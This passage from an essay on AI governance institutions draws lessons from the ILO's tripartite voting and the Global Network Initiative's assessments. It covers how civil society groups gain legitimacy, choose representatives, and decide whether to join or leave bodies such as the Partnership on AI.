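The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency that sets labour standards, has given unions and employers votes since 1919. Each member state sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The delegates vote individually, so a workers' delegate can vote against her own government.

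A new treaty needs two thirds of the votes. If everyone votes, governments and workers together have 75%, enough to pass a treaty that employers oppose. Employers have the other 25%, so to block it they also need about a sixth of the governments. No group can pass a treaty alone, and only governments can block one alone, if they all vote together. This avoids much of the deadlock that comes with giving every group a veto.

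The ILO also limits governments' power to choose who represents workers and employers. A government nominates these delegates, but must do so in agreement with the country's most representative organisations. Anyone who thinks it broke this rule can object, and the conference can refuse to admit the delegate. In 1921, the largest Dutch union federation objected because the government had chosen a candidate backed by three smaller ones. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for the government in 1922, in its first advisory opinion, partly because the three federations together had more members.

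This protection works badly where the state controls the unions. China's worker delegate comes from the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party runs.

When the conference adopts a treaty, each government must put the text before its parliament or another competent authority, normally within a year, and report what happened. The government doesn't have to ratify the treaty.

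Outvoting one side has not always achieved much. In 1996, despite employers' opposition, governments and workers adopted a treaty on people who work from home, but only about a dozen of the ILO's 187 members have ratified it. In 2012, employers disputed whether an older treaty protects the right to strike and refused to agree on which countries' violations a committee should examine, so it examined none that year. In 2023, the ILO's governing body asked the International Court of Justice to settle the dispute.

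AI bodies could copy the ILO's nomination rule more easily than its voting rule. A court can count the members of unions and employers' associations, but it is harder to say which privacy group is the most representative.

### Checking the technology companies

GNI is the closest of the three models to AI. Its member companies promise to respect free expression and privacy when governments demand censorship or users' data. The board has up to six company representatives, three from non-governmental organisations (NGOs), two academics, one investor and the independent chair.

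For major decisions, GNI's charter requires the votes of two thirds of the full board and at least half of each group. On a full board of 13, that means nine votes, including at least three companies and two NGOs. Two NGO representatives, or the single investor, can therefore block a change to the rules. But expelling a company or putting it under special review requires the same majority, so four of the six companies can block action against a fellow company.

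Independent assessors check each company every two to three years, according to *The Assessment Toolkit* from the Global Network Initiative (GNI). The company chooses its assessor from those GNI has accredited and negotiates the fee. Other members can challenge the assessor's independence. The board then decides whether the company is making a "good faith effort" to carry out GNI's principles and is improving over time.

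The fourth round of assessments covered 11 companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, and involved 114 interviews and 88 cases. All 11 passed, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). Perhaps only conscientious companies join, or perhaps the test is too easy. Outsiders can't tell, because much of the evidence is confidential. The public reports combine cases and omit some companies' names so that companies can keep resisting governments' demands, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment Reports* page.

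NGOs on the board see much more company information than the public does, and no law requires the companies to share it. GNI has since involved more NGOs. *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* (Aung, 2025) describes how a task force drawn from the wider membership now makes the first judgement on each company, before the board decides.

The weakest part is the handling of complaints from the public. GNI promises a complaints procedure in the charter, but until one exists, it forwards complaints about a company to that company.

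New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights left the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2016 because it objected to the terms on which GNI was admitting seven telecoms companies. Labowitz and Posner (2016) also wrote in *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* that GNI "struggles to fulfill its most basic functions".

### Rules for an AI body

An AI body with three chambers could require more of them to agree on some decisions than on others. One chamber should be able to put a subject on the agenda or make a developer answer a question, because this takes only some of the others' time. Two chambers could adopt a new safety standard. All three would have to agree before the body weakened a standard or changed its own rules on membership and voting.

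In the body of 100, eight civil society members could then force a discussion of chatbots and children and stop the others from dropping an existing test, but they could not block a new test that industry and governments both wanted. However, an outdated test might survive because one chamber wants to keep it, so independent experts should be able to retire tests that no longer work.

Many AI bodies only give advice and never vote, so they depend even more on the other rules. Nobody has tested these rules by running the same body with and without them. The ratings in the table are therefore judgements based on other industries.

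| Rule | Failure it prevents | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each group selects its own members | The host picks friendly critics | Moderate: the ILO has long experience of it, but it fails where the state controls the organisations |
| Everyone gets the same documents at the same time | A few members settle the matter beforehand | Moderate that unequal information matters, weak that sharing documents is enough |
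| Members publish their funding and other interests | A company or government speaks through someone else | Strong that money and opinions go together, weak that disclosure helps |
| Members who disagree can publish a minority report | The chair presents a disputed text as a consensus | Weak: there are good arguments but few results |
| Decision-makers must answer the main recommendations in writing | Officials ignore the advice | Moderate that it produces answers, weak that it changes decisions |
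| An outsider reviews the body every few years | Members approve their own work | Moderate that self-policing fails, weak on which kind of review works best |

Selection by constituency needs a rule that prevents any single state from vetoing an organisation's participation. A government that objects should have to give its reasons in public and win a vote, and the organisation should be able to appeal. The body also needs a rule against reprisals, a named official to receive complaints, and the power to suspend a government or company that punishes a participant.

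Shared documents have to include drafts, the minutes of side meetings such as the developers' workshops on the EU's Code of Practice, and a summary of any confidential test result.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make biased advice worse. In an experiment by Daylian Cain and colleagues, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this inflated their advice more than those who did not, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. A member with a large financial interest in a decision should therefore declare it and leave the room for the vote.

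Cohen and Suzor suggest letting members publish dissenting opinions and challenge who holds key posts, such as the chair. If three civil society members publish a dissent saying that a chatbot test ignores languages other than English, a journalist or regulator can follow it up, even though the body decided against them.

A duty to respond should come with a deadline, such as 90 days, and apply to whoever has the power to act. A reply from the secretariat is of little use if the ministry makes the decision.

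The outside reviewer should be able to read the minutes, interview former members and publish the findings without the board's approval. A national audit office or a university could appoint the reviewer and pay the fee from the body's budget, so that developers would not choose and pay their own reviewer, as they do at GNI.

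## Whom do civil society groups speak for, and when should they refuse a seat?

Good voting rules do not determine which groups should fill civil society's seats, or whether those groups have any right to speak for the public. Companies and governments like to question that right when campaign groups criticise them, but the question is fair whoever asks it.

Voters can't remove the director of a campaign group as they can a minister. Many groups rely on a few foundations, which can influence what they work on, and the best-known groups are based in cities such as Brussels, London and Washington. Giving such a group a seat can therefore look like giving power to a handful of activists whom most people have never heard of.

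Good evidence supports the complaint about geography. *Pathways to Inclusion* (Gálvez Callirgos, 2025) surveyed 85 organisations, mostly in Africa, Latin America and Asia. Half had taken part in academic research on AI governance, but only 12 had worked on technical standards and eight on international negotiations. The main barriers were lack of money, lack of technical expertise, and not knowing about opportunities to take part. Nearly half the organisations had more than 50 staff and some were universities, so small community groups probably have even less access.

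### What gives them the right to speak?

One reply is that a group doesn't need a mandate to present evidence. If it finds that a hiring tool marks down older applicants, whether the finding is true doesn't depend on who elected the group. Before the 2025 Paris AI summit, more than 40 organisations and individuals claimed "equal legitimacy" with companies and governments, largely on these grounds. Their letter, Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI governance*, says that civil society draws attention to harms others overlook, helps work out how to measure them, and contributes legal and technical expertise.

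Groups can also speak for people whom elections serve badly. Children cannot vote, and a Kenyan harmed by an American chatbot cannot vote in the United States. But a group can claim to speak for people who have never heard of it. The claim is more convincing when the people it covers can hold the group to account, as union members can when they elect their leaders.

Other defenders of civil society say that its job is to challenge power, not to represent voters. AI executives are unelected too, as *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) points out about OpenAI's Sam Altman. A critic needs much less of a mandate than a developer, because the critic usually only asks for an explanation, while the developer makes decisions that affect millions of people.

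These replies justify giving civil society groups a right to see evidence, speak, complain and receive an answer, but they are a weaker defence of a veto. How much risk the public should accept in return for better medicines or cheaper services is a question of values, and neither a campaign group nor a developer has special authority to answer it.

### The call for a moratorium

On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces their statement. They want governments to stop the development, financing and sale of frontier models and start negotiating a binding international agreement,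 and they want investors to pause funding.

The moratorium would last until five conditions were met:

- Independent assessors check advanced models against international safety and human rights standards before release.
- Companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies have a legal duty to prevent harm to human rights and the environment, and executives can face criminal liability.
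- Governments ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including some forms of recursive self-improvement.
- Governments strictly control the use of AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The international standards in the first condition do not exist yet, and governments that oppose a moratorium would have to help write them. A pause on these terms could therefore last many years. The statement defines frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. This definition is also hard to apply, because developers and their critics disagree about which models it covers.

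The signatories are right to say that a handful of companies should not decide how much danger the public accepts, but neither should 60 organisations and experts. They can point to some public support, such as a poll Austin cites in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. Poll answers like this are weak evidence of what people would choose after hearing the drawbacks of a pause, and Americans are a small part of the public that a global moratorium would affect.

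The statement also marks a change in what many rights groups ask for. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* reports that civil society participants at the 2023 Bletchley summit urged governments to put well-established harms first, such as those from automated decisions about welfare. The 2026 signatories still listed fraud, surveillance and lost jobs, but they also cited expert warnings of an existential threat to humanity.

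### Four kinds of group

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which focuses on catastrophic risk, organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement.

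Human rights groups usually start from the people a system affects. Oosterlinck (2026) told UN diplomats on behalf of the free expression group ARTICLE 19 that the priority was AI based on human rights "by design" (*Informal Stakeholder Consultation On the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). Consumer groups focus on products, and unions on work. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike for 118 days in 2023 and won rules requiring studios to get actors' consent before making digital copies of them, and to pay for the copies.

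| Kind of group | What it usually wants | What it might ask about a new chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Bans on some uses, and checks for discrimination and surveillance | Does it treat some people worse than others? |
| Catastrophic risk | Limits on building models that people may not be able to control | Could it help someone build a weapon? |
| Consumer | Safe products, honest advertising and compensation | Who pays if its advice injures a customer? |
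| Union | A say in how employers use AI | Will managers use it to monitor or replace staff? |

These are tendencies, and groups often depart from them. Public Citizen, a consumer group, is one of the plaintiffs asking a Californian judge to freeze new AI models. SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers joined the Future of Life Institute, Pause AI and several religious organisations in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI.

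Groups that worry about the same things often don't work together. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared four open letters on AI published between July and October 2026. All four called for independent oversight, but few people signed more than one, and the organisers had worked separately. Some of the lack of overlap among signatories was inevitable, because the letter with the most signatures, 1,386, was only for employees of frontier AI companies. Pielemeier wants more coordination. He directs the Global Network Initiative, one of the organisations behind the MAP-AI letter, which was another of the four.

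There are also real disagreements. The moratorium's supporters want a binding international agreement, while MAP-AI's signatories don't want to rely on a single treaty.

### If only one of them gets a seat

Suppose a developer proposes to scan every conversation with its chatbot for signs that someone is planning an attack with a biological weapon, and to report suspects to the police. The chatbot has 10 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. The scanner catches nine of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent users, or about 10,000 people, so fewer than one in 1,000 of the people it reports is planning an attack.

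A catastrophic-risk group might support the plan, because a single attack could kill far more than 10,000 people. A privacy group would ask what the police will do to the innocent users, and whether journalists and doctors will stop asking legitimate questions. A consumer group would want the developer to tell customers about the scanning. A union might ask about the staff who have to read the flagged conversations all day.

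If several of these groups have seats, the developer might agree to have trained staff review each case before anyone calls the police, and to delete the cases that aren't reported. If the catastrophic-risk group has the only seat, the plan might pass without anyone asking about the 10,000. If the privacy group has it, the body might reject the plan without looking for a safer version. A host who can choose only one group also has a reason to pick the one whose demands are easiest for it to meet.

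Even four seats would leave people out. None of the four kinds of group has children as its main concern, for example. Before the UN Dialogue in July 2026, a coalition of more than 50 organisations and experts asked for ten measures to make AI safe for children, according to Save the Children.

### Choosing the representatives

| Method | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment by the host | The body needs particular skills quickly | The host can leave out its critics |
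| Self-selection by constituency | Groups know each other and agree on the rules | Established groups can keep newcomers out |
| Election | There is a clear list of voters | Few people may vote, and an organised minority can win |
| Random selection of citizens | The question is mainly about values | Participants need careful briefing, and afterwards they go home |

Appointment is the most common way to fill civil society seats in AI governance, and groups often complain that they can't see how it works. In April 2026, Access Now, Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC and others criticised the Commission for its delay and limited transparency in setting up the AI Act's advisory forum (Statewatch, *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*).

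Letting civil society groups choose their own representatives gives the host less control, but someone has to decide who belongs to the constituency. Only nine of the 85 organisations in Gálvez Callirgos's survey had worked on AI governance through civil society coalitions. If those coalitions chose the representatives, most of the 85 might have no part in the choice.

An AI body has no obvious electorate, which makes elections difficult even if they sound more democratic. In 2000, ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses, let internet users around the world elect five of its directors. Only about 34,000 people voted, and ICANN gave up direct elections two years later.

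For most AI bodies, self-selection with some conditions seems the best choice. A body with four civil society seats could reserve one for each kind of group in the table above, hold an open call for each, and let the groups that respond choose among the candidates. It could also require that at least two of the four come from outside the rich countries. Gálvez Callirgos also recommends reserved seats, and wants international organisations to pay for travel and interpretation, without which a reserved seat may stay empty.

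### An online assembly in Taiwan

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected members of the public to study an issue and make recommendations. A deliberative poll is similar, but it surveys people before and after they discuss the issue to see how their opinions change. Taiwan's government held a deliberative poll on AI and false information on 23 March 2024, with Stanford University and National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University.

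The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random mobile numbers and got 1,760 valid replies, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*. They selected people from these replies to match the population by age, sex and region. The 447 people who took part met online in 44 groups of about ten, 12 of which were reserved for people who worked in digital industries. Everyone received a briefing that outside experts had checked. Software managed speaking time and encouraged quiet participants to speak, and each group put questions to a panel of experts. Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024) reports that 436 people stayed to the end and completed both surveys.

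Participants did better on factual questions afterwards and became a little more cautious. Support for suspending AI systems that break standards on false information fell by 6.9 percentage points to 83.5%. The share who saw AI as having a negative effect on daily life rose by 18.8 points to 34.9%, and the share who saw a positive effect also rose, to 76.5%.

The poll was less useful on who should be in charge. About 85% agreed that large platforms should bear primary responsibility for dealing with false information, and about 86% agreed that the government should. People could agree with both statements, so a minister can't use the answers to choose between platforms and government.

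The participants were also unrepresentative. Fewer than 1% of the people who received a text message sent a valid reply. About 88% of the participants had a university or college education, and 93% used a computer or the internet for work. The organisers had aimed for about 54%, in line with the Taiwanese workforce. Random invitations alone do not produce a representative group if the people who accept differ from those who ignore them.

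It is hard to tell how much the poll affected policy. In April, the ministry discussed the participants' views with large technology companies, which responded positively to the idea of submitting their models to a government testing centre. The ministry also says that the poll will "correspond" to a bill against online fraud, which required platforms to keep fraudulent advertisements off their services and to label deepfakes in advertisements. The cabinet called ministries together in early April to draft the law (Taipei Times, 2024), and it took effect on 31 July (Baker McKenzie, *Taiwan*).

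The timing is consistent with the poll having had some influence, but fraud was already a serious political problem, and the government would probably have acted anyway. The ministry could have made the poll's influence clearer by listing the participants' main proposals and saying which it had accepted and why.

Other countries are interested in citizens' assemblies on AI. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 randomly selected people produced 20 proposals that emphasized privacy, transparency and human control, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

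The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang propose the most ambitious plan, a global assembly on the pace of frontier AI, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026). They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. They would all rather have the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will settle for a hare. A developer or country might likewise prefer a shared slowdown to racing, but it will slow down only if it trusts its rivals to do the same. Landemore and Tang think that trust requires inspections and a witness whom every side finds credible. They don't think evaluators engaged by the developers can be that witness, so they want the assembly to be independent of both developers and governments.

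A global assembly of randomly selected citizens might be a fairer way to judge how much risk people will accept than leaving the decision to companies or campaign groups, even though Washington and Beijing probably wouldn't trust it more than their own experts, and members from authoritarian countries might not be free to say what they think. It couldn't replace campaign groups, because its members couldn't spend years reading incident reports or take a developer to court.

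### Why Access Now left the Partnership on AI

A body can also weaken its critics by admitting them. This is co-optation, in which critics give the body credibility and time but get little influence in return.

Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to discuss good practice with each other and with outsiders. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups. On 13 October that year, the digital rights group Access Now resigned after about a year as a member.

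In its resignation letter, Access Now said that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had found no sign that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society regularly. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership's work could never match that position.

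The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) that changing an industry takes time, and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. As an example of progress, she cited a deepfake detection challenge that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in. She said other companies had changed how they dealt with fairness and transparency, but declined to name them. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where taking a position would do the most good.

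Her request for patience was reasonable, but anonymous examples could not reassure a group that had left over a lack of visible change. More time alone would not have settled the disagreement over facial recognition either, because two of the Partnership's members, Amazon and Microsoft, sold the technology. That June, during the largest protests in American history, weeks of outside pressure had led both companies to pause sales to the police, which the Partnership had not asked them to do.

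Other critics of facial recognition, including Amnesty International and the American Civil Liberties Union, were still members when Access Now resigned. Access Now kept campaigning and in 2021 helped launch an open letter against biometric mass surveillance, which more than 170 organisations signed. The AI Act later restricted live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions that disappointed campaigners. The Partnership published guidelines on AI-generated media in 2023, and OpenAI and TikTok were among the first to back them. A body like this can agree on voluntary guidelines much more easily than on a ban that would stop its own members selling a product.

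### Join, protest or leave

Access Now's experience suggests that a group should compare what it wants with what the body can deliver. A group that wants a better test for chatbots should probably join if the body writes those tests. But if the group wants a ban that the body's members would never accept, it can do more with a campaign or a lawsuit.

| Situation | Usually the better choice |
|---|---|
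| The group sees drafts early, can publish its disagreement and gets written answers | Join |
| The host has already ruled out what the group wants | Protest from outside |
| The host wants the group's name on its website but won't share its evidence | Refuse, and say why |
| The body used to answer the group's questions but has stopped | Set a deadline, then leave |

If a group refuses a seat, the host may give it to a friendlier one. The Partnership on AI had more than 50 other non-profit members, so it could lose Access Now and still say that most of its members were non-profits. Groups have more influence if they agree on their conditions before any of them accepts a seat, and leave together if the host breaks its promises.

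A group that leaves, though, loses whatever it could see and change from the inside. In July 2020, before Facebook's new Oversight Board had begun work, advocacy groups urged five of its members to demand real authority or publicly resign, as Accountable Tech's *Advocacy groups release open letter urging Facebook Oversight Board members* (2020) records. The members stayed, and the following January the board overruled Facebook in four of its first five decisions, although those decisions were binding only for the posts in question.

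Once a group has taken a seat, its staff get used to the meetings and make friends there, so they can easily keep hoping for results next year. Before accepting a seat, the group could write down what results it expects within 12 months, such as one change to a company's policy or a written answer to each of its main recommendations. Its board could then ask someone who doesn't attend the meetings to check whether it got them.

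Some groups can take seats while others refuse them. A protest can make a company more willing to listen to the critics who have seats, and those critics can tell the protesters which demands the company fears most. Access Now did not give up on seats after leaving the Partnership. Less than six years later, it was pressing the Commission over the delay to the AI Act's advisory forum.
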